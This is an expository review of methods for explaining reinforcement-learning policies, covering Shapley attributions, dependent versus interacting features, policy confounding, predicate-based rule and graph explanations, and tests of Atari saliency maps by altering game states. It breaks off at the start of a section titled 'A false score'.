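# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies through human-interpretable features, and the problem of dependent features

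## Policies, state features and the ways of explaining them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Engineers have used it to build programs that play games better than any human and to control physical systems such as fusion reactors. Training gives the agent a policy, which is a rule that determines the action it takes, or the probability of each action, in every situation it can meet. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why the agent chose one action over another. People who test the agent or must decide whether to trust it therefore explain its actions in simpler terms, most often by naming the features of the situation that mattered, for example that a car braked because a pedestrian was on the crossing.

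An explanation like this can fail even when it describes the scene accurately. The feature it names may mean little to the reader, or two features may occur together so regularly that nobody watching the agent can tell which one the policy responds to. For example, the car may have braked because its own brake light was already on, rather than because of the feature the explanation names.

### A car at a crossing

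In a hypothetical driving task, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing and makes one decision every second. Its state consists of four values: its speed, its distance from the crossing, whether a pedestrian is on the crossing, and whether the brake light on the dashboard is on. Its available actions are braking, holding speed and accelerating. After each action, the car enters a new state and receives a reward of −1 for every second on the road and −100 for hitting somebody.

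The return is the sum of all rewards from now on,

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a car that clears the crossing in five seconds has a return of −5, and a car that waits three seconds longer for a pedestrian has a return of −8. A policy π assigns to each state s and action a the probability π(s, a) that the car takes that action. The value function of the policy, written v^π(s), is the return that the car can expect on average if it starts in state s and follows π. If the car has to wait on half of the occasions when it starts from s, the value of s is −6.5.

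A policy also determines which states the car reaches, and how often. A car that always slows down early will almost never be two metres from an occupied crossing at full speed. Its network still produces an output for that state, but that output will almost never appear in a drive.

### The same scene in four vocabularies

A state feature is one measurable part of the state. The four values above are features, but an engineer chose them and could have chosen others for the same scene. If the policy takes a camera image as its input, the features are thousands of pixels, none of which means anything alone. A description by objects would list a pedestrian and a car with their positions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), which reviews more than 250 papers, describes a decision tree for video games that uses this kind of description. The tree works with sprites,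 the small images of characters and things in a game, and their coordinates, so a person can read each split. One can also describe the scene with yes-or-no statements, such as "a pedestrian is on the crossing" or "the car can still stop in time". Some methods in the survey build a graph of the policy from such statements, which researchers write by hand for each environment.

The remaining vocabulary comes from inside the network. Each unit of a neural network produces a number that depends on the input. One unit may produce a high number whenever a pedestrian is near, and another may respond to a mixture of things that has no name. Somebody has to find out what a unit stands for before it can be used in an explanation.

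Statements are far easier to read than pixels, but whoever writes them also decides what to leave out. If the policy responds to the colour of the pedestrian's coat and no statement on the list covers coats, an explanation drawn from the list cannot include that cause.

An interpretable feature is one whose meaning the intended reader understands and can reason with, so readable wording is not enough. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, report on their work with experts who had to use machine-learning models. Social workers who screened reports of child abuse received a risk score from a linear model, one of the simplest kinds, with over 400 features that people had selected by hand and put into words. Most of the confusion and distrust still came from the features, such as one that read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Security analysts found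 the raw network logs more useful than summaries such as the number of failed requests, because they had to look into particular entries anyway. These models made predictions from tables and were not reinforcement-learning agents, but in reinforcement learning, too, whether a feature is interpretable depends on the reader.

### Attribution, counterfactual state and surrogate policy

One way to explain a particular action is attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed. For the braking car, it might give most of the credit to the pedestrian and the distance, and little to the speed. When the features are pixels, the attribution is a heatmap over the image.

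A counterfactual state is an altered version of the actual state in which the policy would have acted differently. It shows what would have had to change to get a different action. For example, if the crossing had been empty, the car would have held its speed. Saulières notes that research on reinforcement learning has made little use of counterfactual explanations. One difficulty is that the altered state may be impossible. If it describes a car that has just braked but whose brake light is off, it is hard to judge how meaningful the policy's output is.

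A surrogate policy is a simple model, often a small decision tree, fitted to imitate the original policy. It is for a reader who wants the rule behind the behaviour as a whole, such as "if a pedestrian is on the crossing and the distance is under 20 metres, brake; otherwise hold speed". The best-known method of this kind, VIPER, extracts a tree from a trained network, and its developers used such trees to check properties like never losing at the video game Pong. These checks apply to the tree, not to the network it imitates. A deeper tree usually imitates the network more closely but is harder to read. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticises explanations of whole policies because researchers often derive them from a limited set of the agent's runs, typically with no formal check on how well they match the agent's real decisions or how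 far they hold in new situations.

### An action, its return and a forecast of the return

The choice of what to explain matters just as much. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish behaviour (the action), outcome (the return it leads to) and prediction (an estimate of that return). In their running example, a car follows road signs. At one junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but the road to the left is exactly as long, so the sign explains the turn but has no effect on the length of the trip.

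Beechey and colleagues use Tic-Tac-Toe to show the difference between explaining an outcome and explaining a prediction. An agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the return from every position is zero. In one position, the opponent threatens to complete a line and the agent has to block. When credit for the outcome is divided among the nine squares, the opponent's two marks receive the most, since an agent without that information might fail to block and lose. If the credit is for the prediction instead, every square receives zero, because the predicted return is zero whatever the board looks like.

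*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) argues that an attribution computed from the value function explains that function's predictions and does not explain the agent's performance. This affects how to read much published work, because a reader who takes such attributions as the reasons for an action, or for its success, misinterprets them.

### The Shapley value

The attributions of Beechey and colleagues rest on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s for sharing out the proceeds of cooperation. It needs a characteristic function v, which gives the value that each group of players can achieve without the rest. Let the players join one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the value rises when that player joins. The Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. For player i, with F the set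 of all players,

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr).$$

The bracket on the right is what i adds to the group C. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of C come before i.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 seats in which a vote needs a simple majority. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. The value v of a group of parties is 1 if the group can pass a vote and 0 if it cannot. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can (with 98, 51 or 51 seats). Whichever party joins second therefore raises v from 0 to 1, and the party that joins third adds nothing. The parties can join in six orders, and each comes second in two of them. Each party's Shapley value is therefore 2/6, or one third, although A has more than twenty times as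 many seats as C.

Shapley proved that only this way of sharing satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between what all players achieve together and what the empty group achieves.
- Linearity: if one adds two games together, with or without weights, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games, with the same weights.
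- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.

Beechey and colleagues remark that nullity follows from the other three axioms, but it does not follow from them as listed here. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, yet gives a share to players who contributed nothing. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* gives a version with only three axioms, but its efficiency condition is stronger: any group that accounts for the whole value of the game must receive all of it, so players who contribute nothing receive nothing. This matters because, when features are correlated, people dispute whether a feature that the policy never uses should receive zero.

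To explain an action, one treats the features as the players and lets v(C) be the probability of the action when only the features in C are known. A policy needs a complete state as input, so one has to fill in the unknown features, either with values that fit the known ones or with values drawn regardless of them. If the features are independent, both methods give the same result.

In the car example, let the car brake exactly when a pedestrian is on the crossing and the crossing is near. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, and both hold now. If neither feature is known, the probability of braking is 0.25. If one is known, it is 0.5, and if both are known, it is 1. The pedestrian feature adds 0.25 when it becomes known first and 0.5 when it becomes known second, an average of 0.375. The distance feature also receives 0.375. As efficiency requires, the two shares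 add up to 0.75, the difference between 1 and 0.25.

### Dependence and interaction

In that calculation the two features were independent, but they interacted. Feature interaction is a property of the policy, and means that the effect of one feature on the action depends on the value of another, as when the distance matters only if somebody is on the crossing. Feature dependence is a property of the states under study, and means that the values of two features carry information about each other. The pedestrian and the brake light are dependent if the car has usually just braked when somebody is on the crossing, even if the policy ignores the light.

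The brake light is a standard example in research on agents that learn by copying an expert driver. As *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes it, a hazard on the road makes the expert brake, which turns on the light, and the learner may mistakenly learn to brake whenever the light is already on.

A single score per feature can hide both interaction and dependence between features. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) considers models that predict a quantity, and scores a set of features by the share of that quantity's variation it accounts for. Longitude and latitude interact in predicting house prices, because each is of limited use alone but the two together are very informative. Closeness to the ocean is useful alone but redundant once the exact location is known,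 because it depends on location. The paper then constructs two cases with identical scores. In the first, the target is the sum of two independent features. In the second, the two features have a correlation of 0.5 and the target also contains their product, with a weight of √6. In both cases, each feature alone accounts for half of the variation and the pair accounts for all of it, because the gain from interaction in the second case exactly cancels the loss from overlap. Shapley values computed from these scores would be one half for each feature in both cases, so they would not distinguish the cases either.

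### Why the policy itself creates dependence

An agent's actions help determine which states it sees next, so changing its policy can change the correlations between state features even when the environment stays the same. By contrast, a model that predicts house prices doesn't affect which houses are near the ocean. Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing during half of a car's approaches. A lit brake light means that somebody is there if the car brakes only for pedestrians, but it carries no information about pedestrians if the car brakes at every crossing.

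Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In their main example, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one. If the agent moves at random, predicting the reward requires both the signal and the agent's final position. Under the best policy, the agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one. Its position then reveals the signal from the first step on, so the agent can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time.

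Suau and colleagues found that agents did learn to forget. They trained some with PPO, a common method that learns only from the current policy's own experience, and then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. The agents' returns dropped because they could no longer pick the right goal. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored older experience, did well when the store held 100,000 steps and worse when it held 10,000. PPO agents also did well when random actions replaced a fifth of their own during training. These are toy mazes, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic settings, though they point to earlier studies in which agents relied on timers or on their own posture.

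A forgetful agent and one that remembers the signal can behave identically in the ordinary maze, which is a problem for explanation. They take the same actions in the same visited states but use different features, so no record of their normal behaviour will separate them. An intervention separates them by setting a feature to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. Under the best policy, an agent that stands on the green goal has always earned +1. If an agent is placed there by hand, the reward may be +1 or −1, because the signal may have been purple. Suau and colleagues define policy confounding by this difference between what one observes under the policy and what one gets by intervening.

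## Rules built from descriptions that people wrote

Several methods produce explanations that are easy to follow. For example, one might say that a car brakes when it is at the light and the light is red. People first write a list of yes-or-no statements about the state, called predicates, and a program then works out which statements go with which action. The program usually has only a record of the agent's ordinary behaviour, so, as in the maze, it cannot separate the effects of two features that always occur together.

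### From recorded states to a sentence

Much of the later work starts from a method for robots that Hayes and Shah (2017) developed in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. It answers questions such as "When do you brake?" and works for both hand-written controllers and policies from reinforcement learning. The program collects the recorded states in which the robot took the action, checks which statements are true in each, looks for the shortest logical formula that covers those states, and puts the formula into words. Hayes and Shah present these descriptions as a way for non-experts to find faults in a robot.

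To see how the shortening works, suppose a car is described by three statements: "at the light", "light is red" and "car ahead has stopped". Suppose also that all eight combinations of true and false occur in the record, and that the car brakes in only two of them, the one where all three statements are true and the one where only the first two are. These combinations differ only in the third statement, so the program can drop it and merge them into "I brake when I am at the light and the light is red". The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a procedure from the 1950s for simplifying logical formulas, repeats such mergers until no more are possible, then picks the smallest set of the resulting conditions that covers every braking state.

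The computation required grows steeply with the number of statements. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 3ⁿ/n for n statements, which is about 5,900 for ten statements and 174 million for twenty.

A worse problem appeared when Terra and colleagues ran the method on standard test tasks. It produced no explanation for CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, or for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. MountainCar's state consists of a position and a velocity. If each can only be "high" or "low", there are four combinations, and 10,000 recorded steps easily cover all four. Once an action has occurred in every combination, the shortest formula for when the agent takes it is "always". A few unusual states are enough to cause this, so the later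 methods ignore rare combinations.

### Policies drawn as graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, draw the whole policy as a graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability that the agent's action leads from one group to another. Readers can use the graph to see what the agent is likely to do next, which a formula for one action doesn't show.

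Their program first groups the recorded states by the action taken. It then splits a group wherever a yes-or-no feature makes enough difference to the value function. The importance of feature f in a group c is

$$I_f(c)=\bigl(q_{f0}(c)-q_{f1}(c)\bigr)\sqrt{p_{f0}(c)\,p_{f1}(c)},$$

where q_f0 and q_f1 are the average values of the states in which f is false and true, and p_f0 and p_f1 are the shares of such states in the group. Splitting stops when no importance exceeds a threshold, whatever its sign. Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest gap in expected return between the best action and the second best, which was 1 in their tests.

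They interpret the importance as the expected change in value when the feature flips. The formula gives a smaller number, because the square root is at most one half and shrinks when a feature is rarely true. A feature that is true in 1% of the states and changes the value by 10 has an importance of 0.995, so it would not cause a split. The graph could therefore omit a rare but dangerous condition.

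The test task was an artificial factory in which the agent makes items out of other items. Each feature records whether the agent has a certain item, so nobody had to write statements or choose cut-offs. With 15 items there are 32,768 states. Given transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states, the program correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. Given transitions from 80% of those states, it was correct 98.7% of the time. The graphs also stayed small as the number of states grew from 32 to over a billion. But the agent started from non-terminal states drawn at random with equal probability, so it met many combinations of items that its own policy might never have produced. This makes dependence between features easier to handle in this task.

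Topin and Veloso did not test their graphs on people. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) later did so in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, comparing Topin and Veloso's graphs with their own, which had labels in English. Their program takes at most 500 recorded steps and clusters similar states by their features, the action taken and the expected return. It labels the clusters only afterwards, using statements that the user has written. MountainCar had ten such statements, including "high up on the left slope" and "moving right slowly".

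The label includes each statement that is true in more than a set share of the cluster's states. The program joins statements with "and" if they are strongly correlated within the cluster and the user has not marked them as mutually exclusive. It joins all others with "or". For one cluster in CartPole, Hayes and Shah's method produced no description, while this program produced a label that excluded very little. It described an upright pole and a cart moving in either direction, on the left or in the middle.

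Liu and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of the agent's actions that the graph predicts correctly, over about 2,000 steps in each of five tasks. Their graphs scored at least as well as two earlier kinds in every task except Cliffworld, a small grid task. Because the labels come after the clustering, badly chosen statements cannot lower this score, so a good score is no evidence that the labels are good.

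Liu and colleagues recruited 163 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one frame from MountainCar, and most also saw a graph. Workers had to find the node that matched the frame. They were then told the correct node and had to predict the car's next action.

| Graph shown | Workers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's kind | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
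| An earlier kind with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| Liu and colleagues' kind | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

(The abstract gives 80% against 10% for the last comparison, which doesn't match these results.) Without a graph, workers did far worse than they would have by guessing among the car's three actions, because the best way out of the valley is counterintuitive. The labelled graph clearly helped, but neither of the other graphs had any words on it, so the study mostly shows that a graph with words is easier to use than one without. The study also didn't compare the labels with sentences from Hayes and Shah's method. A worker who predicts the next action correctly may still be wrong about which feature caused it.

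In a second study, students could ask what would happen if the agent took a different action. In MountainCar, 21 of 44 felt more confident afterwards that they understood the agent, and 8 felt less confident. In a simpler grid task, 15 of 51 gained confidence and 10 lost it.

### Ten properties of a feature

A feature in plain English, such as "moving right slowly", can still be confusing. Many of the features that confused the social workers were in plain English. Zytek and colleagues therefore listed ten properties that a feature may need. They wrote the list for prediction models, so "outcome" in the table means whatever the model predicts. For a policy, the outcome would be the action.

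| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The feature correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts it without an error | A number where the model needs numbers |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form used in training | Horsepower rescaled to a standard range |
| Readable | Readers know the words and codes | "Age", but not "x12" |
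| Human-worded | Readers would put it this way themselves | "The child has no siblings", but not "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | It refers to something real that readers can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Readers have reason to think it bears on the outcome | Horsepower, but not a parent's missing date of birth as a sign of lower risk |
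| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea readers use | "Participation" in an online course |
| Trackable | Readers can trace it to the raw data | An average heart rate shown with the original signal |
| Simulatable | Readers could recompute it themselves | Total miles travelled per year, but not "test grade over time", which has no clear formula |

Developers and theorists mostly want to understand the model, so they need the first three properties. People who make decisions with a model's help, or who are affected by its decisions, need features that are readable, human-worded and understandable. The remaining four properties can matter to anyone. Zytek and colleagues concluded that the social workers needed meaningful features because they already trusted their own way of judging cases, whereas surgeons in another of their projects were used to seeing all of a patient's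 data and needed features they could recompute.

There is little research on how well features meet such needs. Zytek and colleagues found that 30 of 106 papers that mention interpretable features offered some kind of definition, and only one measured interpretability in a user study.

Features that suit a model often don't suit people. Many models need a category such as "wilderness area" split into a true-or-false column for each area, which readers find unnatural. Converting the features back into a form that people like may make the explanation less faithful to the model, because it no longer uses the model's own inputs. A developer can also use the conversion to hide something deliberately. Zytek and colleagues imagine a developer whose model raises the predicted risk of reoffending for black defendants, and who folds race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors".

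### Where "high" begins

Any statement such as "the speed is high" needs a cut-off, and the two sets of needs conflict over where to put it. Zytek and colleagues recommend cut-offs that correspond to real distinctions. The social workers relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager. Forest data could use ecological zones such as foothills and alpine instead of the bands that a purely statistical division gives, such as "2525 m to 3192 m".

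Terra and colleagues found the same conflict in a simulated mobile network. An agent tilts the antennas of seven base stations up or down, and one of its features is the ratio of signal to interference and noise. In their example, an expert calls this ratio high above 13 decibels, but many recorded values lie close to 13, and a cut-off of 10 would divide the data better. However, the expert's cut-off matches the reward, which includes a bonus for a ratio above 13 decibels. An engineer who reads "the ratio is high" in an explanation that uses the cut-off of 10 could easily think that the bonus already applied to that antenna.

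Terra and colleagues set cut-offs automatically by training a small decision tree on each feature to predict the action from that feature alone, then using the tree's splitting points. Compared with cutting every feature at its median, this raised the share of actions that the explanations got right from 33.8% to 49.0% in LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, and from 67.1% to 78.2% for the antennas. It made little difference in CartPole (74.0% against 72.4%).

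A program produces the explanations by grouping similar recorded states and keeping the most frequent combinations of feature levels in each group, in most experiments until they cover 70% of the group. A feature enters the description if it has the same level in all the combinations kept. A large language model turns the user's question into a database query, but the answer comes from a fixed template, because the language models that Terra and colleagues tried for writing answers left out some of the information. Part of an answer to "When will you uptilt?" reads "Interference is below Medium and SINR is between Low to Medium", followed by three more conditions and then further alternatives. The full explanations contained about 20 alternatives on average when each feature had five levels. A radio engineer can read each alternative, but Terra and colleagues did not test whether anyone can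 take in the whole list.

The new program always produced an explanation, but where Hayes and Shah's method also produced one, the two were about equally faithful. With two levels per feature, the new program predicted 41.4% of the actions in LunarLander, against 42.8% for the older method, and 72.6% against 72.0% in the antenna task. Increasing the number of levels from two to five raised the new program's accuracy across all four tasks from 74.7% to 80.2%.

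Terra and colleagues also turned the explanations into rules and let the rules control the task in place of the agent. A rule that fails in the few states that matter most can ruin an otherwise good run. In CartPole, rules that matched 73% of the agent's actions earned on average only 17% of the highest return in that task. In the antenna task, rules with two levels matched 70% of the agent's actions and earned 0.544 per step, close to the agent's 0.554. Rules with six levels matched 80% but earned only 0.505, so rules that match more of the agent's actions can still perform worse in its place.

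### Rules as short as possible

Inductive logic programming learns logical rules from examples. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, the researchers wrote the statements for the rules and a range for each number in them, and the learning program chose the cut-offs within those ranges. For a car at an intersection, the statements included "another vehicle is closer than D", with D between 0 and 100, and "another vehicle is in the same lane". The program uses recorded states and actions to look for the rule set with the fewest parts.

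In a warehouse task, two robots fetch shelves. Under one learned rule, a robot moves forward if it carries nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north, which makes obvious sense. Under another, a robot that carries a wanted shelf moves forward if the other robot is anywhere to the east. The second rule is readable but hardly meaningful in Zytek and colleagues' sense. The policy may respond to the other robot, or the other robot may just have happened to be on that side in the recorded runs.

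Even short rules are easy to misread. One rule for picking up a shelf requires a wanted shelf at distance zero to both the east and the south, which presumably means the shelf is in the robot's own cell, but the paper explains the rule as applying one cell below the shelf.

The paper uses an activation rate to measure how well the rules fit. The rate is how often the rules lead to an action when the agent takes that action. In the warehouse it rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the final rules did not reproduce most of the robots' actions. The measure also does not count false alarms, so a rule to move forward in every state would score 100% for moving forward. The paper reports no user study with these results and treats independence from readers' opinions as a strength of its approach.

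### When two statements always coincide

Suppose the car in the constructed example now always follows another driver who stops at every red light and drives off when it turns green. "Light is red" and "car ahead has stopped" are then both true or both false in every visited state. Only four of the eight combinations occur, and the car brakes in just one of them, when it is at the light, the light is red, and the car ahead has stopped.

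Four different rules fit this record perfectly. They disagree only about situations at the light that the car has never met:

| The car brakes if it is at the light and ... | Red light, no stopped car | Green light, stopped car |
|---|---|---|
| the light is red | brakes | doesn't brake |
| the car ahead has stopped | doesn't brake | brakes |
| both are true | doesn't brake | doesn't brake |
| at least one is true | brakes | brakes |

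Including the two unseen combinations away from the light, 2⁴ = 16 policies fit the record. If the program may assign any action to unseen combinations, the first two rules tie for shortest, and the choice between them depends on a detail such as the order of the statements in a list. Yet a car that follows the first rule will drive into a car that has broken down at a green light, and one that follows the second will run a red light whenever the road ahead is clear.

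A program can also assume that the car doesn't brake in any unseen combination. The shortest formula then contains all three statements, but this assumption is just as much a guess.

The inductive logic approach could return either of the first two rules, because its examples come only from observed states and actions and it favors the shortest rules. The paper also measures how much each feature matters by its share of the conditions in the rules. If the braking rule contained "light is red", that feature would get 50% for braking and "car ahead has stopped" would get zero. With the other rule, the scores would be reversed. For the intersection, the paper concludes from such scores that two statements, whether a vehicle is in front and whether one is in the same lane, are almost unnecessary to represent the policy. That may be true of the rules, but the policy may still use these features,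 since other statements may carry the same information.

The result of Hayes and Shah's method depends on how one runs the minimisation. Quine–McCluskey accepts a list of combinations whose output can be treated as either true or false, and with such a list it drops one of the two statements. Liu and colleagues, however, describe the method as keeping a statement only if it holds in every state of the group, in which case all three would stay.

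Topin and Veloso's program never splits the group of braking states, because all three statements are true in every one of them and so have an importance of zero. Among the other states, the red light and the stopped car have the same importance. If the program splits on one, the other becomes constant in both halves and its importance falls to zero. Topin and Veloso infer that the agent ignores features not used in the splits, but that conclusion would be unfounded here.

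The label from Liu and colleagues' program would include both statements, which would at least show the reader that they occur together. The word joining them depends on their correlation, but if the braking states form their own cluster, neither statement varies within it and the correlation formula divides zero by zero. Terra and colleagues' program would also list both statements. For an unseen state, it uses the nearest known condition. A red light without a stopped car differs by one statement from both the braking condition and the condition for a green light without a stopped car, so the program takes whichever condition comes first.

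All four rules in the table score 100% fidelity on the visited states, so fidelity can't show which one to choose. A reader's judgement of the features can't either, because "light is red" and "car ahead has stopped" are both readable, understandable and meaningful, and Zytek and colleagues deliberately left causal features out of their taxonomy. A person who has to choose will probably pick the red light, because that is why people brake.

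Showing the policy a red light with no stopped car and seeing whether it brakes would settle the question. The random starting states in Topin and Veloso's factory had a similar effect, since they broke up combinations of features that the policy would have kept together. The what-if questions in Liu and colleagues' study change the agent's action but leave the features as they are. The inductive logic paper alters features at random, such as what a robot carries, but only in the logical description. It then checks how well the rules still match the recorded actions, without testing what the policy would do in the altered state.

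## Heatmaps in Breakout and Amidar, tested by changing the game

An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives only pixels, not statements like "light is red". Researchers usually explain its actions with heatmaps, also called saliency maps, which colour the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. Saulières lists 32 works on such maps. Most of the experiments use Atari 2600 games, from a 1970s home console.

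Rule-learning programs work from a record of normal behaviour, whereas a heatmap comes from the network itself, and some kinds of heatmap require feeding the network altered images. A heatmap can therefore, in principle, separate two features that always occur together, but only if altering the pixels also alters the feature a person has in mind. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed the games themselves to test whether people were reading heatmaps correctly.

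### Three ways to compute a heatmap

A gradient heatmap shows how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. For a value function v and an image s, the heat of pixel p is

$$h_p=\left|\frac{\partial v(s)}{\partial s_p}\right|.$$

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied this to a network that separately computes the value of the state and the advantage of each action, which is how much more return the action brings than the policy does on average. In the racing game Enduro, the value heatmap highlighted the score and the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage heatmap highlighted cars that were about to hit the player. The same screen can therefore have two quite different heatmaps, one for the predicted return and one for the choice of action.

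Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient heatmaps hard to read and blurred small patches of the image instead. For each patch, they mix the original image I with a blurred copy B, using a mask M that is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and falls towards 0 around it. The heat is the resulting change in u, the network's raw scores for the actions:

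$$I'=(1-M)\odot I+M\odot B,\qquad h=\tfrac12\,\lVert u(I)-u(I')\rVert^2,$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. They make a second map from the change in the value function.

The formula adds up the changes for all actions, so a patch can be hot without mattering much to the action the agent takes. Suppose three actions have the scores 2, 1 and 0, and blurring a patch changes them to 2, 1 and −2. The heat is 2, but the agent still prefers the first action, whose probability only rises from 67% to 72%. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found evidence of this problem. They replaced the learned weights of four agents' networks with random ones, beginning with the output layer. This should change a heatmap a great deal, because the output layer turns the network's calculations into a choice of action. Greydanus and colleagues'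 heatmaps changed little, but they changed much more when Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action's score.

The third kind of heatmap works with whole objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, find each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, then paint over it in the background colour. The heat of the object is

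$$w=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a),$$

where Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, and s_o is the screen without the object. A positive w marks an object that raises the estimate, such as food, and a negative w marks one that lowers it, such as an enemy. Objects are easier to recognise than patches, but the maps were still hard to use. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and asked whether a set of object heatmaps belonged to the clip. They were right 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

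### Altering pixels and altering a feature

A game stores its state in memory, including the ball's position, the remaining bricks and the score. It draws the screen from this state, and the agent's network receives the screen as input. All three kinds of heatmap alter the screen after it is drawn, so the altered image may not correspond to any state of the game. In Breakout, for example, no position of the ball produces a smeared ball, so the network has never received an image of one. Painting over the ball produces a screen that does occur in Breakout, after the player has lost a ball and before the next is in play, so the network may respond as if the ball were lost.

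The results also depend on how the pixels are altered. Huber and colleagues tested five methods by starting from a completely altered image, restoring the hottest pixels first, 84 at a time, and measuring how quickly the network's output recovered; no method was best on all measures. When the altered pixels were random noise and the output measured was the advantage, randomly generated heatmaps did better than all five methods in two of the four games, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Every method beat the random heatmaps in those two games when the altered pixels were black instead.

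Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention on an image, depending on what changes besides the pixels:

| Intervention | Game state | Feature under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Same | Mirroring the whole scene |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Also changes | Moving the player to another place |

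A fat-hand intervention, a term from research on causality, unintentionally changes something else that matters. Whether an intervention is fat-hand depends on the feature under study. For example, mirroring the screen preserves "there is a tunnel in the wall" but changes "the ball is on the left".

Most heatmaps are made by distorting the input image. They can show that the network's output depends on certain pixels, but testing whether the agent responds to a tunnel requires moving the tunnel intact and seeing what happens.

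### What researchers inferred from heatmaps

Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, spread across 11 papers, that cited heatmaps as evidence. For all 46, researchers interpreted the hot regions as what the agent was focusing on. For 40 of them (87%), they also proposed an account of what the agent had learned. They had backed only three of the claims with further experiments.

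Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another was that an agent playing Enduro celebrates early when it has almost reached its target. The evidence for this was that the heat moves from the cars to the counter.

Researchers checked three of the 46 claims, and each check supported the claim. In one, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent left it there. In another, they turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down in Space Invaders. The agent kept shooting from the same side and failed to clear them. In the third, heatmap-like images suggested that an agent hadn't learned to surface for air in Seaquest, and further games showed that it mostly died of suffocation.

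To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

> {features} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

In Breakout, a researcher might infer from salient bricks that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The researcher can then change the game in a way that preserves the tunnel and check whether the heatmap still highlights it.

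Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set each part of the game state. They trained agents with A2C, a method in which one network learns both a policy and a value function, and computed all three kinds of heatmap.

### A tunnel in another place

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, and the ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then bounces above the wall and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues observed that the far left of the wall suddenly became hot in the value heatmap and stayed hot for about 70 frames. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

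Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, which moves the tunnel without changing its shape. The heat on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and grew when it moved right. If the heat were a response to the tunnel itself, it would have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained the change. To test this, they also moved the ball and the paddle to the far left, but the original pattern of heat still did not reappear. They concluded that the heat depends heavily on location.

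This refutes the claim that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels wherever they are. The agent could still be aiming at tunnels in the place where it normally digs them. The experiment measured the heat, not where the agent sent the ball, so it gives more evidence about the heatmap than about the agent's aim.

### A false score

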